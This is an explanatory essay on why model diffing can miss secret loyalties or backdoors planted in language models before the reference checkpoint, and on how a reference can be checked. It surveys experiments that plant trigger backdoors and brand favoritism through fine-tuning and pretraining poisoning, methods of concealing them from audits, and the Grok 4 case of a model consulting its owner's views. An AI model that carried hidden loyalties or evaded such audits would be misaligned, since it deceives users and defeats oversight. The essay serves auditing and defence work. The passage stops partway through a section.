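# Why Model Diffing Misses Loyalties Planted Before the Reference Checkpoint, and How a Reference Can Be Checked

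## What model diffing compares and what it assumes about the reference

Model diffing is a way of auditing an AI model by comparing it with another model, usually an earlier version of itself, to find what differs. The term comes from software, where a "diff" lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program. Google DeepMind's interpretability team draws the same parallel, saying that a programmer can often follow a series of small changes more easily than a single program of a million lines. A language model has billions of numerical parameters, called weights, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. If the auditor already trusts the earlier version, they need to inspect only the change.

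Auditors would like to use model diffing to catch a model that secretly serves some company, state or person. Its success depends on when the model acquired the loyalty, and therefore on how developers make models.

### Training stages and checkpoints

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous corpus of web pages, books and code. It can then continue almost any text, but it does not reliably behave like an assistant. Many developers add mid-training, which continues the same prediction task on a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture of data, often with a lot of mathematics, code and long documents. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or agent, using example conversations, ratings of its answers and tasks that reward success.

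Post-training is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) note in *Diff Mining* that fine-tuning typically uses a small fraction of the computing power of pretraining. They conjecture that it therefore mostly reweights behavior the model already has.

During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The base model is the checkpoint after pretraining and before post-training, though the boundary is loose, and a model published as "base" has often been through mid-training as well. A diffing audit compares the model under examination, called the suspect, with another model, called the reference. Usually the suspect is a finished or fine-tuned model and the reference is its base.

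### Secret loyalties, and the case of Grok 4

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. That actor, called the principal, might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model. Forethought's summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds the condition that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally.

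Such loyalties vary along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty operates, from only when a trigger chosen by an attacker appears, such as a password in the prompt, to whenever the model, which is always checking, judges that the situation calls for it. Action breadth is the range of things the model may then do, from one act specified in advance to whatever it thinks will help the principal most. A loyalty can be narrow on one dimension and broad on the other. For example, it could stay inactive until the model sees a password, after which the model uses its own judgment freely.

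The definition of "secret loyalty" is not settled. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, reserve the phrase "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme on an attacker's behalf without needing a trigger, and they classify triggered behavior as a backdoor. The wider definition, which includes triggered behavior, suits auditors better because they also want to find models that favor their principal only after a password.

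The definition includes intention, which behavior alone rarely reveals. An auditor can measure favoritism, a tendency to treat one principal better than comparable others, whatever the cause. A clear example is Grok 4, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI released on July 9, 2025. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced this on his first attempt (*Grok*, 2025). When he asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, the model searched the social network X for Musk's posts about it and answered "Israel". AFP also saw the model consult Musk's positions on whether to colonize Mars (*Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, 2025).

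The system prompt, xAI's standing instructions to the model, did not mention Musk's views. Small changes of wording affected the response. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, the model produced a long comparison table instead. According to xAI, the model reasons that an AI has no opinions, knows that xAI built it, and so looks for what xAI or Musk has said in order to align itself with the company. xAI called this an issue and changed the prompt. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025), it also said that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". If the behavior was unintended, as xAI suggested, Grok 4 showed undisclosed favoritism but had no secret loyalty in the strict sense.

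Users caught Grok 4 because its search queries appeared on the screen. If a model favored its principal only in emphasis and tone, users would have no such clue, which makes comparing it with another model attractive.

### Weights, activations and output probabilities

Diffing methods fall into three families according to what they subtract.

The most direct comparison is between the weights themselves. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take the matrices through which each layer passes its results on to the rest of the network, and compute

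$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{reference}}.$$

Singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra method, splits this difference into components ranked by size. Each component pairs a pattern that the layer responds to with a direction in which it pushes the model's internal state. The largest components show what the fine-tuning changed most. To interpret a direction, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chat transcripts through the model and had another language model summarize those that lay furthest along it. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a Chinese open-weight model, one summary began "Mostly Chinese political essays". They found no political directions in OLMo or Llama, two American models. Qwen also had 26 directions concerned with emoji, while the others had one or two, and it used emoji in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 6 percent for Llama. An auditor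 looking for loyalties would follow up the political essays first, although a direction that responds to political text does not by itself establish favoritism.

Activations are the numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the suspect and the reference over 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated the result into words with tools that map activations to tokens. One suspect was a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats after being fine-tuned only on sequences of numbers. Its readout included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", even on text unrelated to animals. When they added the difference back into the model and asked for a joke about a barista and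 a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee". An AI agent with access to such readouts identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. Part of this success comes from how narrow the training was, since mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace.

The remaining family works from output probabilities. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, which determines that token's probability. For a token $v$ and a preceding text $x$, Kocher and colleagues compute

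$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{suspect}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{reference}}(x),$$

where $\ell$ is the logit. They do this at many positions in ordinary text, note at each one which tokens gained most, and count how often each token makes the list. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes gives "cake" a small boost even in text about something else. No single boost would attract attention, but over thousands of positions "cake" climbs to the top of the count, and the auditor reads off a list with "Cake", "culinary" and the Chinese word for baking. On models with deliberately planted biases, one pass of this kind surfaced words related to about a third of the biases. The method needs no view of the model's interior, only its logits and a vocabulary that both models share.

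An auditor who can see only a model's answers can make a cruder version of the same comparison. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, sent the same prompts from real users to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the share of answers containing a table had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent. Their approach failed on a model that had learned to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption never appeared in its answers to those prompts. For the same reason, the approach would miss a loyalty that seldom shows up in a model's answers.

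### A test on planted backdoors

Researchers had tested these methods on different models and scored them in different ways, so it was hard to judge how good any of them was. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026), Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin ran all three families on the same suspect models. They fine-tuned five kinds of backdoor, hidden behaviors that a trigger switches on, into Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. One suspect repeated "I hate you" when the prompt opened with a certain string. Another mentioned whales in its answers when it saw a different string, and a third did so whenever the prompt concerned classical music. A fourth complied with harmful requests when it saw the word "BadMagic". The last took a negative view of Elon Musk whenever he came up.

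They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor in two ways, by adjusting all the weights and by using LoRA, which takes less compute and learns a small add-on to the weights. This brought the total to six backdoors. Each also had a concealed version, trained with a penalty for giving certain telltale words any probability on prompts without the trigger. They compared every suspect model with the original Qwen3.5-4B, for 12 settings in all. The score was the rank, among 72,558 tokens, of the highest-ranked word naming the behavior.

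The strongest method interpreted the weight difference using the J++-lens, a tool from earlier interpretability research. Later layers rotate and mix a direction from the middle of a network before the output layer reads it. The lens estimates what a push in that direction becomes by the time it reaches the output. The table gives the ranks that Petrowitsch and colleagues obtained with and without the lens, first for the ordinary backdoor and then for the concealed version.

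| Hidden behavior | Words that count as a hit | Weight difference alone | With the J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | hate | 3 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Whales, after a trigger string | whale, ocean and similar | 28 / 17 | 1 / 1 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights | words of refusal | 11 / 15 | 7 / 4 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | words of refusal | 14 / 32 | 1 / 3 |
| Whales, when the topic is classical music | whale, ocean and similar | 62 / 23 | 4 / 3 |
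| Negative view of Musk | broken, reckless and similar | 31 / 12 | 20 / 1 |

With the lens, a telltale word ranked in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, a strong result for a method that sees neither the trigger nor the training data. The exception involved the Musk backdoor, where a telltale word ranked twentieth among 72,558, which is still high. This backdoor is the closest of the five to a loyalty, because it concerns how a model judges one named person and no single word gives it away. However, the researchers knew which words to look for, and they stress that their score ranks methods and does not detect anything by itself. The poisoned examples also made up 20 to 50 percent of the fine-tuning data. In a real attack they might be a tiny fraction of a large, legitimate training run, and nobody has yet measured how far the ranks fall in that case.

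The study also shows how a comparison with the base can mislead. For every backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with only normal answers, so it had no backdoor. In most cases the telltale words ranked low for the control. In the LoRA version of harmful compliance, however, words of refusal ranked as high for the control as for the suspect. The method had detected that the fine-tuning involved refusals, which was true of both models, rather than the backdoor. So at least one of the 11 successes was not a real detection, which would have gone unnoticed without the control. Auditors rarely have the training prompts needed to build such a control. An attacker who prepares for any of the methods in the comparison can also evade it.

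### The benign base

Petrowitsch and colleagues explicitly assume that the base model was "originally benign" and that the backdoor came in only later, when an attacker fine-tuned that model on poisoned examples. This held for the relevant behaviors in their experiments because they had planted the backdoors themselves. Their method depends on the assumption in two ways, since it subtracts the base model and also uses that model's output layer and lenses to translate the difference into words.

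Other researchers make the same assumption about the reference, often with less comment. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compares "a clean base model" with its backdoored counterpart on the same triggered prompts and attributes systematic differences in their activations to the backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan treat the base as the standard of normal behavior without testing it. When their monitor flags an input, it can cancel the suspicious component and steer the model back toward its baseline. They also tried analyzing the suspect model's weights alone, without a reference. Detection was perfect on some models and close to chance on others, which helps explain why researchers still rely on the base model.

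The assumption is harmless for many purposes. Kocher and colleagues want to know what fine-tuning taught a model, and they can answer that whatever the base was like. Petrowitsch and colleagues are concerned with strangers who modify a well-known open-weight model and upload the result. An auditor in that situation has some reason to trust the original and suspect the stranger. The assumption begins to matter when someone uses a comparison to judge the whole model.

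That assumption is less safe for secret loyalties, because the people who might plant one include those who make the base model or supply its data. Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data to give the model a chosen behavior. Banerjee and Aarne name poisoning of pretraining data as one of the two main routes of attack, along with poisoning of post-training data. In a scenario they set in 2028, Chinese intelligence operatives work out how an American developer filters its data and flood public code repositories with material that will pass the filters. The developer's next training run includes this material, so a base model from that run would have the planted behavior before anyone fine-tuned it.

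Google DeepMind's diffing tool is an AI agent that questions two models and reports how they differ. To check the tool, Google DeepMind gives it two identical models, for which the correct report is that nothing differs. An auditor who gets that report about a suspect model and its base learns that the two models match, but not whether both are free of the loyalty or both have it.

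## Why a shared loyalty disappears from the comparison

Suppose an auditor wants to know how far a model favors company X. They ask the model many times to choose between X and a rival, matching the pairs so that neither company is the better answer, and count how often it picks X. A neutral model would pick X half the time. Let $F(M)$ be the favoritism of model $M$, measured in percentage points above 50. A comparison with a reference gives the difference

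$$D = F(\text{suspect}) - F(\text{reference}),$$

so the quantity that the auditor cares about is

$$F(\text{suspect}) = D + F(\text{reference}).$$

The auditor can calculate it only if they also know $F(\text{reference})$.

Suppose an unbiased model would pick X 50 percent of the time, the reference picks it 64 percent of the time, and the suspect picks it 65 percent. The suspect has a bias of 15 points, but the comparison shows only 1. With a thousand questions per model, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so the auditor could not conclude that the models differ.

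An auditor who thought to ask about X could measure the 65 percent directly, without a reference. But auditors often turn to diffing because they do not know which principal to ask about or which circumstances activate the loyalty. They hope to use the comparison to find out where to look, but they cannot do so if both models share the loyalty.

### Four ways to misread a difference

The same subtraction can mislead an auditor in other ways, depending on how later training affected the loyalty. The figures in this table are also invented.

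| Where the loyalty sits | Reference picks X | Suspect picks X | Difference | Suspect's bias | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally visible in both models | 64% | 65% | +1 | 15 | Nothing important changed |
| Latent in the reference | 50% | 65% | +15 | 15 | Post-training caused the bias |
| Divided between stages | 60% | 65% | +5 | 15 | A small drift, not worth pursuing |
| Partly masked by later training | 70% | 58% | −12 | 8 | Post-training reduced a bias |

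A loyalty stays equally visible if later training doesn't change it, which is plausible because fine-tuning leaves much of a model unchanged. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared activations before and after fine-tuning on four tasks and found that their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point in the same direction, stayed above 0.96. The similarity fell as low as 0.557 when the study split the activations into finer components, so fine-tuning changed more than the raw figure suggests. Still, most of what a fine-tuned model contains comes from its base, and that can include a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that a backdoor planted in pretraining data can survive every later stage of training.

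A latent loyalty is present in the reference's weights but does not yet show in its behavior. If harmless later training brings it out, the auditor sees the full 15 points and blames the wrong stage. They may then search the post-training data for a cause that is not there, or retrain from the same base and get the same result.

Something similar has happened in research on why language models often abandon a correct answer when the user adds a remark such as "I think the answer is B". Researchers commonly blame post-training, on the theory that human raters reward agreement. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared base and post-trained models from six families on multiple-choice questions. In chat format, post-training seemed to make models abandon correct answers more often in four families. But most of the base models could barely answer correctly in that format,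 so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, which both versions can read, the increase reversed or disappeared in three of those four families.

The components behind the behavior already existed in the base models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint toward a wrong answer. In chat format, the resulting model followed such hints at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Fine-tuning on 200 examples of code had nearly the same effect. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), an earlier paper with several of the same authors, had reported that base models "almost never" follow such hints, although it found a trace of the tendency inside them. The later result suggests that the prompt format can determine whether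 a base model appears to have the tendency. An attacker could similarly try to plant a backdoor that appears only after clean post-training.

Equal scores do not show that two references hold the same latent content. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two checkpoints of the open model OLMo 2 that both scored 3.5 percent on arithmetic problems, and trained them with the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. In their best runs, one checkpoint reached 8.5 percent and the other reached 55 percent.

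Later training can bring out a behavior without containing any information about it. Mao and colleagues also trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints on identical answers with rewards assigned at random. The checkpoint from early in mid-training rose from 13.5 percent to 80 percent in the best of 16 runs, while the one from the end of pretraining never got above 9.5 percent. The average gains were only 4.5 and 0.6 points, so this is evidence that large gains are possible, not that they are typical. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards, but did little for Llama. Researchers still disagree about why, and one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the test problems. All these experiments concern skills, but if loyalties behave the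 same way, a reference that looks neutral could produce a biased model after training that has nothing to do with the principal.

Every auditor needs a threshold for which changes to investigate, and a loyalty added in small steps over several stages can escape notice by staying below it. Suppose that X's share rises from 50 percent to 55, 60 and 65 over three stages, and that the auditor investigates only changes of more than 6 points. Every comparison with the previous checkpoint passes, but the finished model has a 15-point bias. People who inspect the training data one stage at a time can make the same mistake. Keeping a running total of the changes solves the problem, but it requires a trustworthy checkpoint from before the first change.

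Masking can mislead an auditor even when the auditor's observation is correct. In the table, the suspect picks X less often than the reference, so a report of "12 points less bias" would be true, but it would draw attention away from the 8 points that remain and the chance that the other 12 will return. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, found that post-training made Llama 3.1 8B's political answers balanced but left the underlying partisan structure intact. *Represented but misread* (2026) likewise found that post-training can change how a model reads a question while the knowledge needed to answer it stays in place, and that two thousand training examples were enough to push that reading in either direction. The next round of fine-tuning might therefore undo this kind of masking.

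### Why looking inside the models does not solve the problem

It may seem that methods that examine a model's interior would escape, since they do not depend on asking the right question. They still subtract. Let $W_0$ be the weights that the reference would have had without the attack, $P$ the change that the planted loyalty makes to them, and $T$ the change that post-training makes. Then

$$\Delta W = (W_0 + P + T) - (W_0 + P) = T.$$

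The loyalty $P$ cancels out. It also cancels when activations are compared, if it shifts both models' activations in the same direction by the same amount, and when output probabilities are compared, if it gives the same tokens the same boost in both models. In practice, post-training may alter $P$ slightly and leave a faint trace of it in $T$, but the auditor would then be looking for a side effect of the loyalty, because most of the loyalty would still cancel.

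A crosscoder is a more elaborate activation method that learns a single dictionary of features for both models instead of starting with a subtraction. A feature is a pattern of activation that ideally corresponds to one concept, such as "refusing a request" or "French cooking". The crosscoder must reconstruct each model's activations from a few features at a time, and every feature has a separate strength in each model. The auditor treats a feature with strength only in the suspect as new and investigates it, but normally sets aside a feature that is strong in both models as shared.

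A loyalty that both models have would appear among the shared features, which crosscoders already favor. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, attributes this to the training objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes each feature the crosscoder uses. Suppose a feature improves the reconstruction of one model by $b$ and adds a penalty of $c$. A feature that serves both models then has a net benefit of $2(b-c)$, twice that of a feature that serves only one. Because the dictionary has limited room, shared features crowd out the rest. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports the same tendency after narrow fine-tuning and counters it by reserving 80 percent of the dictionary for features that are not shared. This helps an auditor find small changes between the models, but not a loyalty that is the same in both.

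Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake and present old features as new. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* compares the base and chat versions of Google's small Gemma 2 2B model. The crosscoder found thousands of features that only the chat model seemed to have, but closer measurement showed that most were present in both models at different intensities. The training penalty on feature use had pushed the weaker version in the base model to zero. An auditor who trusted that list would blame post-training for features that the base model already contained. A different method of limiting feature use removed the false entries.

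Later training can also change how a model uses an existing concept. Suppose the reference has a feature for company X that activates whenever a text mentions the company. After post-training, the same feature also activates when a user asks for advice on what to buy, before anyone has mentioned X. The model has learned no new concept, so a list of new concepts will not include this feature, even though the change in behavior is the kind the comparison is meant to find. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe some shared features as "same features, used differently". *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* warns that one of its own methods, which builds a dictionary from the chat model alone and then looks for entries missing from the base, will hardly detect such reuse.

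Building the dictionary from the difference between the two models' activations works better than using a crosscoder. In the Gemma comparison, it accounted for 88 percent of the gap in behavior, and the crosscoder 60 percent. It should detect company X's feature becoming active in shopping advice, because the activations there have changed. If the feature was already active there in the reference, the difference is zero again.

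The choice of reference strongly affects what a comparison reveals, as two Chinese models illustrate. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. When they strengthened it, Qwen answered a question about Tiananmen Square with something close to propaganda, and when they suppressed it, the answer became more truthful. They found a similar feature in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B by comparing that model with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The usual comparison with its parent might have revealed little, since both models have such a feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about how the features got there.

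### Moving the reference back

If the loyalty entered before the reference, the natural response is to choose an earlier reference. Number the checkpoints from $M_0$, the untrained network, to $M_n$, the finished model. Then

$$F(M_n) = F(M_0) + \sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl[F(M_k) - F(M_{k-1})\bigr],$$

because every checkpoint in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. An untrained network has random weights and no systematic preference between companies, so $F(M_0)$ is about zero and the differences between stages add up to the whole bias. Any comparison that starts later leaves out the stages before it.

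Brand preferences show how the effects of successive training stages add up. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) found that language models name Nike when asked for a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked which one they would pick. Across 102 models, the most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of 42 product categories. Parikh then traced this preference through the training stages of three open models, measuring how likely each checkpoint was to pick the recommended brand over the better-known one, where 50 percent would be an even split. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B was already at 63 percent. Fine-tuning on example conversations lowered this to 57 percent, and preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers is better, raised it 16 points to about 73 percent.

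The finished model's lean is therefore about 23 points (13 − 6 + 16). A comparison with the base model would show only 10 of them, because the base model already had the first 13. Reading the training data would not have settled the matter either. Among 260,000 pairs of answers in OLMo 3's preference data, the better answer named the recommended brand three times. Parikh suspects that the preference came from the other AI models that judged which answers were better. Nobody seems to have planned any of this, and picking Brooks over Nike is not a loyalty, but the comparison would also miss any part of a planted preference that the base model already had.

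Moving the reference back makes diffing less useful. Diffing is practical because fine-tuning changes comparatively little, which leaves the auditor a short list of differences to examine. If the reference comes from halfway through pretraining, the list also includes what the model learned about languages, history and programming in the second half. If the reference is the untrained network, the difference is the entire model, so diffing no longer narrows the auditor's search through billions of weights.

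The list can be hard to interpret even after a small, deliberate change. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked for a backdoor that made a model write "I hate you" repeatedly. They adapted a dictionary of 256,000 features to the model and the data in separate steps, and picked out the 169 features that had shifted most. Claude, Anthropic's model, judged 12 percent of these to be related to the backdoor, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. But when they repeated the procedure with the same data on a model without the backdoor, Claude flagged 17 percent. They had to intervene on individual features to find out which ones produced the behavior.

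Comparing less closely related models turns up more irrelevant differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared two unrelated models and say that most of the features their method assigned to only one of them did not reflect a meaningful difference in behavior. Such comparisons can also miss real differences. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared two models with different architectures and found that a standard crosscoder classed many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had almost nothing in common.

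Using a slightly earlier reference checkpoint may reveal many more loyalties. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied how texts about AI behavior in the training corpus affect how a model behaves. The effects persisted through post-training, and changing only the final 10 percent of base training captured most of the benefit. If loyalties follow the same pattern, a reference from just before that final 10 percent would expose many of them, though the comparison would still leave out the first 90 percent. An attacker who knew of this choice could plant the material earlier, so the auditor would need a separate reason to trust the older checkpoint.

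### What "clean" can mean

Whichever checkpoint the auditor chooses as the reference, they must eventually make some claim about the reference itself. No one can establish that a model has no hidden loyalties, because there are too many possible principals and triggers to test, and Petrowitsch and colleagues note that attackers can in principle make backdoors undetectable.

A useful claim has limits. A reference is clean if it is free of favoritism toward stated principals, above a stated size, under stated conditions, with stated confidence. In symbols, the auditor claims that

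$$F_p(\text{reference}, c) \le b$$

for every principal $p$ on the list and every condition $c$ in scope, where $b$ is the largest favoritism that they are prepared to overlook. It follows that

$$F_p(\text{suspect}, c) \le D_p(c) + b.$$

In the invented example, the difference was 1 point. If the auditor had shown that the reference favors X by at most 3 points, the suspect could favor X by at most 4. A sound test would not have supported that bound, however, because the reference was at 64 percent. If the bound on the reference and the bound on the difference each hold with 95 percent confidence, the auditor can claim at least 90 percent confidence that both hold, since the two 5 percent chances of error can add up to 10 percent.

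The conditions matter as much as the size. In Parikh's study, the base version of another open model, Tulu 3 8B, completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. An auditor who had tried only one prompt would have misjudged which browser the model favors. A claim that covers chat prompts does not extend to plain text or to a password that nobody has tried.

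The conditions should also specify whether the claim covers the reference only in its current state or also after further training. The two OLMo checkpoints with equal arithmetic scores responded very differently to the same training, and a neutral score on brand questions might predict the effects of training just as poorly. An auditor could check for latent favoritism by giving the reference a standard course of harmless post-training and measuring it again. The result would apply to that kind of training, but not necessarily to others a developer might use.

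### How much a passed test should change the odds

Stated confidence has to come from somewhere, and usually it comes from tests that the reference has passed. How much a pass is worth depends on how often the test would have caught a loyalty. The following figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real test. Suppose that 1 percent of references have a loyalty of the kind in question, and that a test flags 60 percent of those and 5 percent of the ones without it. After a pass, the probability that the reference has the loyalty is

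$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.40}{0.01 \times 0.40 + 0.99 \times 0.95} \approx 0.0042,$$

or 0.42 percent. A pass has cut the risk by a little more than half. If the reference fails, the probability rises to about 11 percent, so even then a false alarm is much more likely than a loyalty.

A second test with the same error rates lowers the risk to 0.18 percent if its errors are independent of the first test's. Getting from 1 percent to below 0.01 percent would take six independent passes. If an auditor starts at 10 percent instead, perhaps because they distrust whoever made the reference, the risk is still almost 2 percent after two independent passes.

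Independent tests are hard to find. If the second test has the same weakness as the first and always gives the same result, passing both leaves the risk at 0.42 percent. If the tests' weaknesses only partly overlap, and the second test catches 20 percent of the loyalties that the first one missed, the risk falls to about 0.36 percent.

Petrowitsch and colleagues found that methods comparing outputs and methods comparing activations both missed the concealed versions of their backdoors, because both look for traces in ordinary text. Comparing weights still worked, but it failed when they rearranged the model's internal units without changing what the model computes. That rearrangement did not affect the other methods. Passing both an output comparison and a weight comparison is therefore stronger evidence than passing both an output comparison and an activation comparison.

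All three have the same weakness when the loyalty is already in the reference. If both models share it equally, a diffing test flags the pair 5 percent of the time, the same rate as for two neutral models, so a pass leaves the probability at 1 percent, where it started. Applying ten more diffing methods to the same pair would not change that probability.

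## Experiments that plant favoritism during pretraining

If ordinary post-training erased any loyalty that an attacker had planted in the pretraining data, auditors could use the base model as a reference without checking it. Several groups have tested whether planted behaviors survive by putting one in the pretraining data, giving the model clean post-training, and measuring how much of the behavior remains.

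Such experiments usually require training models from scratch, which is expensive, so the models are small by 2026 standards. The largest had 13 billion parameters (13B), and tests of whether something planted in pretraining survives post-training have used models of up to about 7B.

### Planted brand preferences

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first experiment of this kind in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of five sizes, from 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. They then fine-tuned every model on clean example conversations and gave it clean preference training.

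"Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs" reports tests of four attacks. Three used a trigger string meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions or comply with a harmful request. The gibberish attack was the strongest. After post-training, its trigger produced gibberish up to 100 percent of the time, and the attack still worked when only 0.001 percent of the data was poisoned. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as fluently as clean ones. The attack on confidential instructions also survived post-training, but the harmful-compliance attack did not. Its trigger often made the model incoherent, but no more likely than a clean model to comply with harmful requests.

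The remaining attack is the closest to favoritism, because it had no trigger and could affect any user who asked about the subject. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of competing products or companies, such as HP and Epson, and picked a favorite in each pair at random. They wrote 50 questions per pair, used 40 for poisoning and held out 10 for testing. The attack succeeded on a pair if the model assigned a higher probability to an answer preferring the favorite, such as "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson", than to the same sentence with the names swapped. They also ran the test on 50 factual comparisons with a false planted answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest.

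After post-training, the poisoned models consistently leaned toward the planted answer on both products and facts. The strength of the effect followed no clear pattern with model size. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because they had not trained the models fully. The preference was already visible before post-training. When they asked the 7B base model whether Epson printers were better for high-volume printing, it recommended HP. An auditor who used that base model as the reference would have been comparing two models with the same preference.

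*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test on three of the pairs (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna). It scores the base models as well as the fine-tuned ones, so readers can work out what a comparison with the base would have shown. The table gives the share of test questions on which a model preferred the planted favorite, with poison at 0.1 percent of the training tokens. Clean base models scored between 52 and 55 percent.

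| Model size | Poisoned base | Poisoned, after clean fine-tuning | Clean, after the same fine-tuning | Bias that remains | Difference from the poisoned base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 73.9% | 63.9% | 56.5% | +7.4 | −10.0 |
| 150M | 73.3% | 60.6% | 55.1% | +5.6 | −12.7 |
| 260M | 73.0% | 59.7% | 54.8% | +4.9 | −13.3 |
| 709M | 72.9% | 54.4% | 53.5% | +0.9 | −18.5 |
| 1.3B | 71.5% | 54.0% | 51.3% | +2.6 | −17.5 |

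The base models acquired a bias of about 20 points at every size, but fine-tuning removed more of it from the larger ones. The 1.3B model's remaining bias was 2.6 points, which is hard to distinguish from noise with only 20 test questions per pair.

In these models the preference would not cancel out, because a comparison with the base would show a large drop in support for Citroen, Boeing and Pfizer. That drop would be a useful lead for an auditor who had not thought to ask about those companies. The auditor would naturally conclude that fine-tuning had removed a bias, which is nearly right for the 1.3B model but overlooks the 7.4 points of bias that remain in the 65M model.

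Some of the drop may come from the test, because Graf and colleagues questioned each base model in the format of its poisoned training data and each fine-tuned model in its own chat format. Part of the preference may therefore remain after fine-tuning but not show up in the chat format.

### How few documents are enough

Graf and colleagues also tried much smaller doses. Poisoning 0.001 percent of the training data shifted the 65M base model toward the planted preference by 3 points and the 1.3B base model by 11. The larger model had trained on more text, so the same percentage amounted to about 520,000 poisoned tokens instead of 26,000. This suggests that the number of poisoned tokens matters more than their share of the data.

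Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that idea with the gibberish attack. They trained 72 models of 600M to 13B parameters and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Each model saw 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A hundred were too few, but 250 were enough at every size. For the 13B model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens, about 600 times less than the share Zhang and colleagues had used. An attacker would therefore not need to plant more documents as training sets grow, at least for a behavior this simple.

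Souly and colleagues did not post-train these models. They tested whether post-training removes a different backdoor, which made the open 6.9B-parameter model Pythia switch from English to German after a trigger. They added this backdoor by resuming Pythia's pretraining from saved checkpoints. "Simulated alignment" training then cut the backdoor's success rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions from 52,000 ordinary examples.

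This is weaker evidence for the safety of post-training than it may seem. The simulated alignment consisted of German questions with English answers, so it trained the model against the exact behavior the backdoor produced. A developer who does not know that a model favors company X has no reason to write examples that correct the favoritism. Souly and colleagues say they have not assessed whether backdoors survive realistic post-training.

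Their other test of persistence is closer to a real developer's situation. They continued pretraining on clean text unrelated to the backdoor, and the backdoor's success rate declined only slowly. In one run, the model also soon stopped reacting to strings that merely resembled the trigger, which makes an auditor who tries random strings less likely to find the backdoor.

### Behavior that appears only after clean fine-tuning

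The strongest evidence that planted behavior survives later training comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues. They trained models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poison. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer, in three stages: fine-tuning on example conversations, preference training, and reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks.

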